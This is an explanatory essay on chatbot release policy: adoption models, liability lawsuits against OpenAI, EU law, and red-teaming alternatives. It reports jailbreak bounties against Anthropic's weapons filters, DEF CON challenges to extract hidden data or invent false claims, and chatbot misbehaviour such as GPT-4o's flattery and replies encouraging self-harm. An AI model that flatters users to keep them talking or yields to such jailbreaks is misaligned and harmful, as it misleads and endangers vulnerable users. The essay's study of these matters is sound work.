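A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its power. In the sector with the most to lose, damage is five times output. If disaster struck at the outset and the sector could not switch back, its losses would be worth 336 times its starting yearly output at the lower growth rate and 2,050 times at the higher one. These figures assume that nobody ever repairs the damage. If people could repair it within a decade, much faster adoption would be best, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are better read as an illustration than as advice.

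Irreversibility matters as much to Acemoglu and Lensman's argument as it does to Gans's. If every sector could switch back at once, their planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. Their argument for delay depends on assuming both that adoption is irreversible and that society can learn about the technology without adopting it.

Changing only the assumption about learning reverses the advice in the two-period example. Suppose again that *μ* is 0.3 and the planner can withdraw the technology, but that laboratories have a 50% chance of detecting any harm during the first period, whether or not the public uses the technology.

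| How people learn about harm | Value of releasing to everyone | Value of waiting one period |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | 0.43 | 0 |
| Only in laboratories, with a 50% chance of success | 0.025 | 0.225 |

The harms, benefits and odds are the same in both rows. Waiting wastes time if people can learn only from a model's use, but if laboratories learn regardless, releasing it early exposes people to harm without adding to what anyone learns.

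Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They concede that early adoption may help people learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, replies that the effects of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real use.

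Past chatbot failures give each side some support. Any tester could have discovered that Grok would undress women in photographs. OpenAI learned that people would use GPT-3 for medical spam only after real customers had access, though a limited number of them was enough. Danish psychiatrists were able to search hospital notes for harm linked to chatbots only after patients had started using them. A policy of always releasing early or always testing first will therefore be wrong for some failures.

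### When the developer decides

Companies decide when to release chatbots, not a planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies will adopt a dangerous technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. In their example, a firm in a sector where the damage would be four times output acts as if the damage would be only twice output. They suggest taxes that vary by sector, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved reasonably safe.

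Making companies pay for the damage they cause works badly as a remedy if they underestimate the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. When testing was cheap, combining compulsory tests with liability for harm to others came close to the best outcome, even if a company could not pay for all the damage it caused.

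Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) revised the paper in May 2026 and changed its recommendation. In the new version, liability alone gives the best result if the developer and the rest of society agree about the risks and the developer can pay in full. But they may well disagree. With *d* = 4, a developer who puts the probability of damage at 0.1 expects to pay 0.4 in compensation and therefore expects a release to earn 0.6. A regulator who puts it at 0.3 expects the same release to lose 0.2. The regulator could try to correct this with a tax based on what the developer believes, but developers would then exaggerate their worries to pay less.

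Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator should first decide whether a system is uncertain enough to need a trial. If it is, the regulator limits the number of users, looks at the results and then either allows a general release or orders the company to withdraw the system. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without anyone needing to know the developer's beliefs, even if the developer can't afford to pay for all the damage. Both versions of the paper call for compulsory testing, but the 2023 version backs it up with liability and the current one with official approval.

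The newer result follows partly from the researchers' choice to judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which in their model are always at least as pessimistic as the developer's. If the developer's optimism is justified, a compulsory trial delays a useful product for little gain. The regulator also has to understand the trial's results and resist pressure from the company, and the researchers mention the risk that powerful firms will shape the rules.

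*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) assumes a regulator with less information. The developer learns in private, and the regulator does not know what the developer might learn, how fast, or whether it can learn anything at all. The safest rule is to let the developer work freely up to a fixed limit and then require it to stop. The limit guards against what the paper calls *weak optimism*, when a developer has become confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would stop. For example, a developer that bears half of a damage of 4 will go ahead if the probability of damage is below 0.5, while society would want it below 0.25. If months without a disaster lower the estimate from 0.6 to 0.4, the developer will go ahead even though society would still want it to stop. A regulator that is also learning can move the limit, but should do so only when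 its own beliefs change.

Companies may also choose not to look for harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) examines a firm that can divert resources from developing a product to investigating its dangers, while the regulator can investigate only after launch. If the regulator would allow a product whose dangers are unknown, a firm that reveals them gains nothing and may be fined. If the regulator would ban such a product, the firm might investigate to avoid the ban, but not if the fine for a known harm would take all its profit. The rules that lead the regulator to act efficiently therefore leave the firm with no reason to investigate. Competition makes each firm investigate less, although several firms together may discover more than a single firm would.

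That analysis concerns products that are hard to change after launch, so it applies only loosely to a chatbot, which its maker can retrain. A developer has more reason to look for a fault if it can repair it. That reason is weakest when the repair would make the product less popular, as making a chatbot less flattering could.

Rivalry can also speed up releases when the danger is a shared catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing towards advanced AI. It finds that each will release too early, even if it fully accounts for the risk of its own ruin, because it ignores the risk to the other developer.

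### Reversible for the company, or for the user?

In Gans's model, a technology is reversible if people can stop using it. Stopping prevents further harm but doesn't undo harm already done. OpenAI reversed its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day, which makes chatbots look well suited to early release, but the safeguards it introduced after Adam Raine's death could not undo his parents' loss.

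If injuries last, what society learns from early release may not make up for them. Suppose the planner can withdraw the technology after the first period, but anyone it has harmed suffers the same loss again in the second. Each unit of early release then adds *δμd* to the expected loss. Releasing at once is now best only if *μ* is below *b* / (*d* + *δb*), or about 0.20, compared with 0.39 when the harm stops once the technology is withdrawn. The new limit is even lower than the 0.25 that applies to a planner who learns nothing.

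Many chatbot failures, such as a wrong film title or a clumsy cover letter, end with the conversation, and for these the more generous limit is reasonable. A company could treat the two kinds of failure differently within one product, accepting the risk of factual slips in an early release but holding back a feature, such as a more affectionate personality, until it had tested the effect on vulnerable people.

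Reliance on chatbots could also become hard to undo, even if no single version of a chatbot is hard to withdraw. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) describes a theoretical model in which simulated people do a task either with their own skill or with AI, and copy whoever is more successful. Skills improve with practice and fade with reliance on AI. A temporary benefit, such as a period of low prices, can leave the whole population dependent on AI after the benefit has gone. A free plan, or a free year of a paid one, could be such a benefit. Real users may keep their skills better than the simulated ones. The 625 Americans in the abstinence trial described earlier could be paid to give up AI for up to two weeks, though people who relied on it most would have been unlikely to volunteer.

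### Who learns, and what do they do about it?

In Gans's calculation, information is valuable because the planner stops using a technology that proves harmful. With free chatbots, the company usually learns about harm first and may be the only one that does. Outsiders rarely see private conversations, so a regulator may not have the evidence it needs to act.

A company may continue even after it learns of the damage, depending on how its share of the damage compares with its share of the benefit. When the damage is four times the benefit, a company that keeps all of the benefit will continue unless it bears at least a quarter of the damage. If it continues, the knowledge benefits nobody, and the early release in the example with *μ* = 0.3 is worth −0.38 to society instead of 0.43.

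The same comparison can also favour the company. Users seem to value free chatbots highly, so the company captures only a small part of the benefit. If it captured 10% of the benefit and bore 10% of the damage, its decisions would match society's. The claim that private firms move too fast is therefore strongest for harm that a company can ignore, such as a false belief that pleases the user or a fabricated picture of someone who isn't a customer, and weaker for visible failures that drive customers away. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the GPT-4o update without any regulator ordering it to. How much a company has to pay after a failure depends on the law and its insurance, which the next section covers.

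### Would a small trial teach as much?

The case for a wide release depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the population using the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues use a more flexible rule, in which a trial with *n* users succeeds with probability (*n*/*κ*)^*α*. Here *κ* is the number of users needed to be certain of learning about the harm, and *α* is below 1. A trial with 1% of *κ* succeeds 10% of the time if *α* is 0.5 and 63% of the time if *α* is 0.1. Gans's rule is the limiting case in which *α* reaches 1 and *κ* is the whole population.

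In the reversible example, with *μ* still 0.3, a trial on 1% of the public has an expected loss of only 0.002. If the trial is certain to reveal any harm, the plan is worth 0.628, compared with 0.43 for a full release. The trial remains the better plan as long as it has at least a 76% chance of revealing the harm. A laboratory test that exposed nobody would need about a 75% chance. Both thresholds fall if a full release might also fail to reveal the harm because users do not recognise it.

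A trial on 1% of ChatGPT's free users could easily be large enough to produce many kinds of failure, since even a one-in-a-million failure would occur hundreds of times a week. Recognising a failure would be harder than producing it, but the trial's 11 million users would be easier to monitor closely than a billion. The trial would be much less informative if it included only eager subscribers, as the first trials of OpenAI's Dots did.

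Testing first has a drawback when a technology is probably safe. At *μ* = 0.1, releasing to everyone is worth 1.41 and a perfect trial on 1% is worth 0.82, because 99% of people go without the benefit for a period. Supporters of early release can fairly point out that some pupils would have to wait for a tutor. The loss depends on how long a period lasts. A trial that takes a year to reveal slow psychological harm delays far more benefit than one that reveals a dangerous medical answer in a week.

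Gans (2024), the economist who made the case for faster adoption, has also called for small trials. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in June 2024, he wrote that society should "engage in more small-scale experiments" to find harms while it can still limit the damage. He also wanted ways to make AI adoption more reversible. These proposals are consistent with his theory, which shows that people sometimes have to use a technology to learn about it. The theory supports everyone using it at once only because of its assumption about the chance of discovery.

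But some harms may appear only when a large group uses a technology together. Gans gives the example of education, where AI may discourage students by making assessment harder but may also offer new ways to learn, and where it would be hard to show in a laboratory how schools will adapt. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as an example of irreversibility, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary education even after people find that they harm learning. If both points are right, the formula for irreversible adoption applies. With the numbers used above, the best choice under that formula is to start with only some schools if the probability of harm is between about 0.15 and 0.29, and with none if it is higher.

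## Who pays when a failure harms someone?

When a chatbot injures someone, that person or their family bears the cost unless they can make somebody else pay. In 2025, OpenAI's American terms of use capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous year, whichever was greater. A free user could claim up to $100 and a Plus subscriber up to $240. A court may refuse to apply the cap when someone has died, and it does not bind state governments or people who never used the product. American law offers four main ways to recover more.

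### Four ways to recover the cost

In a *negligence* claim, the injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused the injury. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine. The parent might argue that a reasonable developer would have tested questions about doses and found the fault. If no reasonable test would have found it, the claim will probably fail.

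Under *strict product liability*, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that the maker was careless. A design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits and a safer design was feasible. A missing warning can also make a product defective. A developer that tested thoroughly could therefore have to pay for a failure that its users discovered, although many states count only risks that somebody could have foreseen.

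Consumer protection laws forbid misleading or unfair business conduct. A state that sues over a misleading safety claim does not have to prove that the claim caused a particular death. It can seek fines and an order to change the product, but the fines normally go to the state rather than to the people harmed.

A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, such as polluting a river. A court can order whoever is responsible to stop it and pay to fix it. It is uncertain how far this extends to software. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, TikTok and other companies over children's mental health.

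| Route | Must the chatbot be a product? | Does it work if the chatbot was free? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No | Yes |
| Strict product liability | Yes | Probably, if a business supplied it |
| Consumer protection | No | Usually for states, less reliably for individuals |
| Public nuisance | No | Yes |

### Product or service, free or paid?

Futurism explains that technology companies like to describe their creations as services, like electricity, because product liability law applies only to products. But calling a chatbot a service removes only the claims that don't require proof of carelessness. Futurism is wrong to add that services also escape negligence claims, since people regularly sue doctors and builders for negligence.

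The most important ruling on this point concerned Character.AI, a companion chatbot that Megan Garcia blames for her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go forward. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, written partly by Garcia's own side, celebrated the decision as recognising Garcia's right to hold developers responsible for "a defective product". Conway's order was narrower, treating the app as a product only so far as the claims concerned faults in the app itself, and not the ideas its characters expressed.

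That distinction will be hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly part of an app's design. A reply that encourages self-harm expresses an idea, but a grieving parent could also call it the result of faulty training. No jury decided the matter, because Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several like it.

A company may be liable for harm caused by a product even if the product was free. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American product liability law, covers businesses that give products away to promote their use or some other commercial activity. A free AI plan that brings in subscribers and advertising revenue seems to fit. Not having paid can be a bigger obstacle under consumer law. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, lets a private person sue only if they have lost money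 or property, which someone who paid nothing may struggle to show.

Companies also cannot assume that free users are bound by their terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge refused to enforce a clause about where users could sue, because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give clear enough notice of the terms. That ruling concerned where a privacy suit could be heard, but a user could make the same argument against a limit on compensation.

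### Florida's ten counts

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts. Four are based on the state's consumer protection law and accuse OpenAI of unfair, unconscionable and deceptive conduct, and of collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. Two allege negligence and gross negligence, and two allege strict product liability, for a defective design and for missing warnings. The last two are fraudulent misrepresentation, which names only OpenAI, and public nuisance.

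The complaint describes ChatGPT as an online service in some places and as a product in others. Both terms matter legally because the federal rules on children's data cover online services, while strict liability requires a product. The same thing can be both under different laws.

Like the Raines, Florida alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google. The state claims that OpenAI spent one week on tests that needed months, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Much of this comes from press interviews with former employees. The complaint also says that OpenAI's preparedness team, which checks for catastrophic risks, later called the process "squeezed".

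The state uses this allegation in several counts, each of which requires different proof. To prove deception, the state must show that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. To prove negligence, it must show that better testing would have prevented harm, which is harder. ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations, so three more months of short tests might have missed the failures that the complaint describes.

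Florida also presents iterative deployment itself as evidence of recklessness. In its complaint, it quotes Altman's remark in an April 2025 interview that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by deploying them "while the stakes are relatively low". Florida responds that the stakes are not low, and lists suicides and murders. The remark shows that OpenAI chose to learn from public use, but not that it skipped a test that would have worked.

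As examples of OpenAI's marketing, the complaint cites the claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a farm, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of experts with doctorates. It says the advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI can point out that the chatbot displays such a warning. A court may have to decide whether a general warning about mistakes is enough to correct a specific promise about teenagers' safety.

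In its complaint against OpenAI, Florida treats users' conversations as a form of payment. The state's consumer protection law covers anyone who provides a good or service "by sale, rental, or otherwise", and the complaint says OpenAI provides ChatGPT in return for money or "valuable consumer data". If a court agrees, free users will have nearly the same protection as subscribers. The complaint also says OpenAI starts collecting data from people without an account before showing them any terms, so those people could argue that they never agreed to limit their claims.

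The complaint also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations, partly to get more training data. It offers little evidence for that motive, and subscriptions and advertising would give OpenAI a stronger reason to prolong them.

According to EPIC, a privacy group, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from describing ChatGPT as safe and from collecting children's data without notice and consent. The state also seeks damages and a fine of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer protection law.

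### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states have the same lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety without good reason. They also say it rushed from one model to the next with too little testing, and used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking.

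Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states call the harm foreseeable and say OpenAI led people to believe it tested ChatGPT adequately. Their case therefore resembles Florida's deception count more than a traditional injury claim. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) lists the three laws Nebraska relies on. Two cover consumer protection and deceptive trade, and the third sets rules for the design of online services used by children.

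Some lawsuits demand more than compensation. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, and that some want to restrict work on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026) reports that Arkansas wants a pause on advanced model testing and $10,000 for each violation.

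The size of such a fine depends on what counts as one violation. If a misleading advertisement is a single violation however many people see it, the $10,000 fine is trivial for OpenAI. If each person it misleads counts as a separate violation, misleading 100,000 people would bring the fine to $1 billion.

The states have reason to think this approach can work. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children, ending a trial over teenage addiction to social media and settling claims by nearly every state. Fortune adds that the incidents behind the suits against OpenAI may all predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that the company introduced in August. That would not excuse earlier deception, but it could make a judge less willing to order new safeguards.

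A company's in-house testing can also put outsiders at risk. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI too, alleging that it endangered the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards (ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026)).

### OpenAI's answers

In its reply to the eight states, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said it would work with states on rules for the whole AI industry, "not just one company".

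In court, OpenAI has mostly disputed that it caused the harm or had a duty to prevent it. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, it argued mainly that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). That argument is a serious obstacle for any family whose relative was already ill.

OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn people whom ChatGPT users later attacked. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans. In December 2026 it made a similar request about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on a TechCrunch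 report, OpenAI said it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times.

Unlike a therapist, OpenAI has no professional relationship with its users and cannot examine them, which helps its legal position. But a therapist's duty comes from learning about a danger that others cannot see, and a company that monitors conversations may learn of such dangers too. If courts base the duty on what a company knew, companies may have a reason to monitor less, but without any duty, a company can collect warnings of violence and ignore them without being liable.

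### The private cases and the federal inquiry

The families' lawsuits share several legal theories. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines call ChatGPT defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that another family also accuses OpenAI of deliberately aiding or encouraging their son's suicide, a claim that requires more than proof of a bad design.

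On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to put twelve cases from four Californian counties under one judge for shared questions of law and evidence. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused all twelve until that judge was appointed. OpenAI supported the plan, but the Raines and First County Bank, the claimant in another case, opposed it. The petition alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails", and acknowledges that higher courts have decided very little about harm from chatbots. Coordination should make rulings more consistent, but the Raines, who had sued five months earlier, had to wait for the other cases.

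On 13 April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause a related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, because he had "substantial doubt" that the Californian proceedings would settle every issue in it (Daily Journal, 2026). His decision concerned which court should hear the dispute, not whether OpenAI was responsible.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, began examining the effects of chatbots on children (Bloomberg Government, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 2026). In October 2026, it confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

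These inquiries may reveal how companies test their models, which few outsiders have been able to check. They are less likely to lead to compensation for anyone who was injured. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, though it can fine one that breaks the rules on children's data.

### Europe's new liability law

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still arguing about. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software as a product. The directive's introductory text includes AI systems and software used over the internet, so a developer cannot avoid the directive by calling a chatbot a service. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

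The directive covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". It exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The free plans of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are commercial, so their users should have the same rights as subscribers.

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Chatbot companies keep control of their models after release, so a company that introduced a sycophantic update like the one of April 2025 could not defend itself by saying that the original model had been safe.

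A developer can avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. The test is what anybody could have known, so it does not help a company that simply failed to look. It applies for as long as the company controls the product. Suppose a model has a fault that no available method could reveal until user reports expose it a month after release. People injured in the first month, including those whose reports exposed the fault, might receive nothing, while those injured afterwards could claim. Countries that already deny manufacturers this defence may continue to do so, and others may remove it for particular types of product if the public interest justifies this.

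The directive should also make it easier to prove a case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, as long as this is likely. Contracts cannot exclude or limit these rights, so a $100 limit would not affect them.

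The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it would not compensate someone for an unnecessary tax bill caused by bad advice. The women shown undressed in fake pictures made with Grok could claim under the directive only if the experience had made them ill, though other laws may help them.

Companies may also argue that a bad answer is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when the newspaper had meant minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs because its software composes the advice, but no court has yet decided how much this matters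 under the new directive.

The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Models already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. It is unclear how large an update must be before an existing chatbot counts as a new product.

### Consent before release, monitoring afterwards

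The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for testing high-risk AI systems on people before they go on sale and another for monitoring them afterwards. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits.

| | Trial in real conditions before marketing | Monitoring after marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | People must give informed consent, with an exception for some police work | The Act requires none |
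| Outside approval | A national authority must approve the plan, though in some countries 30 days' silence counts as approval | No approval of each update or comparison |
| Duration | Six months, with one possible extension of six more | As long as the system is in use |
| Leaving | People can withdraw at any time and have their data deleted | People can stop using the system, if they have a choice |
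| Undoing decisions | The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions | No equivalent general rule |
| Serious incidents | The developer must report them, and fix the problem or stop the trial | The developer must normally report them within 15 days |

A developer needs consent to test an unfinished screening program on 100 job applicants, but not to screen a million applicants with it after launch. This is because a high-risk system must meet safety requirements before it goes on sale, so the people it assesses afterwards should face less danger. That reasoning fails if the most serious failures appear only in wide use.

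A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is not normally high-risk, so neither set of rules protects most of its users. Since August 2025, the Act has instead required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act does not require these developers to ask users for consent to an A/B test.

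The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Until then, the Act's contrast between consent and monitoring will matter little in practice.

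### Where the cost falls now

Injured people and their families still bear most of the traceable losses. In the rulings against OpenAI, courts have so far decided where cases will be heard and what evidence the public may see, but not how much the company must pay. A family may wait years for a judgment, and someone with a milder injury may never find a lawyer willing to take the case.

Private lawsuits may make a developer pay for only a small share of the harm. Suppose that one injured person in 20 sues, half of those who sue receive money, and the payments cover 80% of their losses. The developer then pays for 2% of the total harm. In the previous section's example, the damage was four times the benefit, so a company that kept all of the benefit would continue unless it had to pay for at least a quarter of the damage. Because only one injured person in 40 receives money, each payment would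 have to be ten times the person's loss to reach that level.

Large fines could make up the difference, so the states' suits may influence developers more than any one family's claim. A settlement as large as Meta's would be more than a third of OpenAI's annualised revenue. Developers also spend money on lawyers and extra safeguards, and lose business, but they do not publish these costs separately.

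Insurers appear to be limiting their share. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than 2% of a settlement the size of Meta's. Verisk, which writes standard insurance contracts for the American market, has since offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Because policies are private, outsiders can't tell how much of a large judgment an insurer would pay.

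The public pays when a hospital treats someone in a crisis or the police respond to an attack. Governments have begun trying to recover some of this money. Florida says the alleged nuisance has imposed severe economic costs on the state, and British Columbia is among those suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge. No government has published a reliable total, which would be hard to calculate without knowing which crises a chatbot caused.

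Private settlements widen the gap in the evidence. Character.AI and Google did not publish the terms on which they settled with Garcia and the other families, so other developers cannot learn what those failures cost. The Tumbler Ridge cases may leave a fuller record because, according to Bot Mutiny, a federal judge refused to keep the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT entirely secret and allowed only narrow redactions.

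## What could replace testing on the public?

A developer can prevent some injuries by finding failures before the public does, whereas compensation reaches people only after they have been hurt. The developer can pay people to look for failures, recruit volunteers, release a model gradually, or test it on simulated users and old conversations. These methods miss different failures, and most still expose someone to risk.

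### Paid red teams and bounties

A red team can include people who recognise faults that most users would miss. A chemist, for instance, can tell whether a model's instructions for making a poison would work. More than 50 outside experts helped to test GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that most of them came from cybersecurity or from work on online abuse. Such a group is more likely to find ways of misusing a model than to notice how its replies affect a lonely pensioner.

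A *bounty* opens the search to more people and pays only those who succeed. Anthropic used bounties to test filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In the first round, it offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants succeeded in an estimated 3,000 hours of trying, but the filters also refused too many harmless requests. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week, and 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with it. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a jailbreak that worked on every level, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

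That is a cheap way to find a serious weakness, partly because the other 335 people were not paid. Bounty hunters also look for what the company has offered to pay for. A jailbreak is easy to define and verify, but it would be hard to write bounty rules for discovering that a chatbot makes people slightly lonelier each month.

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that describing red-teaming as a technique hides the people who do it. Some are company employees, but others are volunteers or contract workers, often overseas. In one early project, Anthropic told several hundred untrained online workers to "make the AI behave badly", then had them rate how harmful the results were. Outside experts may receive prestige or free use of a model instead of money.

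Red-teaming can be disturbing. A red-teamer may have to invent a plan that a child abuser would use, type it in and read the reply. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own values. They acknowledge that little research exists on red-teamers, and draw mostly on studies of content moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Paid testing may therefore move some of the harm from users to workers. But an employer knows who its testers are, and can limit their hours and pay for counselling. It cannot do this for an unknown teenager who encounters the same fault at home.

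Confidentiality is a further problem. Non-disclosure agreements may prevent employees who find a fault from discussing it publicly, and outsiders seldom learn how many of the faults a red team found were fixed. Companies have a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret while they repair the model. That reason no longer applies once the repair is done, and it never justified withholding the number of faults found or the working conditions of the people who found them.

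### Organised public events

The largest early attempt to test chatbots in public took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hackers' conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models from different developers. They worked through 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to invent a false claim about a politician. Graders accepted about 15% of the conversations as successes. The participants were trying to cause failures, so this figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter them.

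The organisers removed technical barriers so that people who could not program, even children, could take part. This brought in a wider range of people than most company red teams have. The organisers also hid which company had made each model, which probably made companies more willing to join but prevented the public from learning which chatbot had done worst.

Events like this are small next to public use. A popular chatbot with a billion conversations a day has 17,000 in about a second and a half. These events are more useful when the participants know something the developer doesn't. In January 2024, election officials and other specialists tested five leading models with questions that American voters might ask, and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One model said that people in California could vote by text message, which a red team without election expertise might have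 found plausible.

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues studied red-teaming for the research institute Data & Society through 26 interviews and observation of three public events. In most of the exercises they describe, organisers give a group access to a model, invite it to provoke bad behaviour, and use the results to correct the model and test later ones. The researchers value this work but consider it too narrow, because military and security red teams also examine the organisation that runs a system. The sycophantic GPT-4o update supports their point, because prompts could have exposed the model's flattery but not that the company would overrule its own testers.

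Singh and colleagues also observe that the public gets to judge only models that companies have already built. Participants can report that a companion chatbot manipulates lonely people, but nobody has asked them whether the company should make one. The researchers therefore see public events partly as a way to teach people how models fail. Events can do that well even when the developer learns nothing new.

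### Opt-in trials and staged release

An opt-in trial gives an unfinished model to people who know they are testing it. In May 2025, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for people who wanted to give direct feedback before a launch. The plan applied only "in some cases" and set no date, number of participants or rule for choosing models, so it is hard to hold the company to it. It is unclear whether or how often OpenAI has used such a phase since. Its early trial of Dots with Pro subscribers was similar in some ways, although those customers were paying for a product.

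Google has recruited volunteers more openly. According to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*, it invited "power users" who enjoy trying new technology to apply for a limited number of places in a Trusted Tester programme for its Gemini app. Such volunteers consent more fully than ordinary users but, like OpenAI's Pro subscribers, are not typical users.

A company could correct for this by recruiting a representative panel and paying it. Paying 10,000 people $20 a week for four weeks would cost $800,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of running a free plan. A failure that affected one person in 1,000 would probably affect about ten panelists. But at the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, only about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To learn how a model affects such people, the company would have to recruit more of them and have clinicians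 monitor them, as the researchers who tested Therabot did.

A staged release can limit how many people are exposed without depending on volunteers. If OpenAI had held its sycophantic update at 1% of users until it finished monitoring the effects, the update would have reached about 5 million people instead of 500 million.

The company might also have taken longer to recognise the fault, because part of the evidence was a public outcry and the ratings from its small A/B test had looked good. A pause between stages helps only if the review measures the relevant harm and a bad result can stop the next stage.

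### Could a chatbot go through a drug trial?

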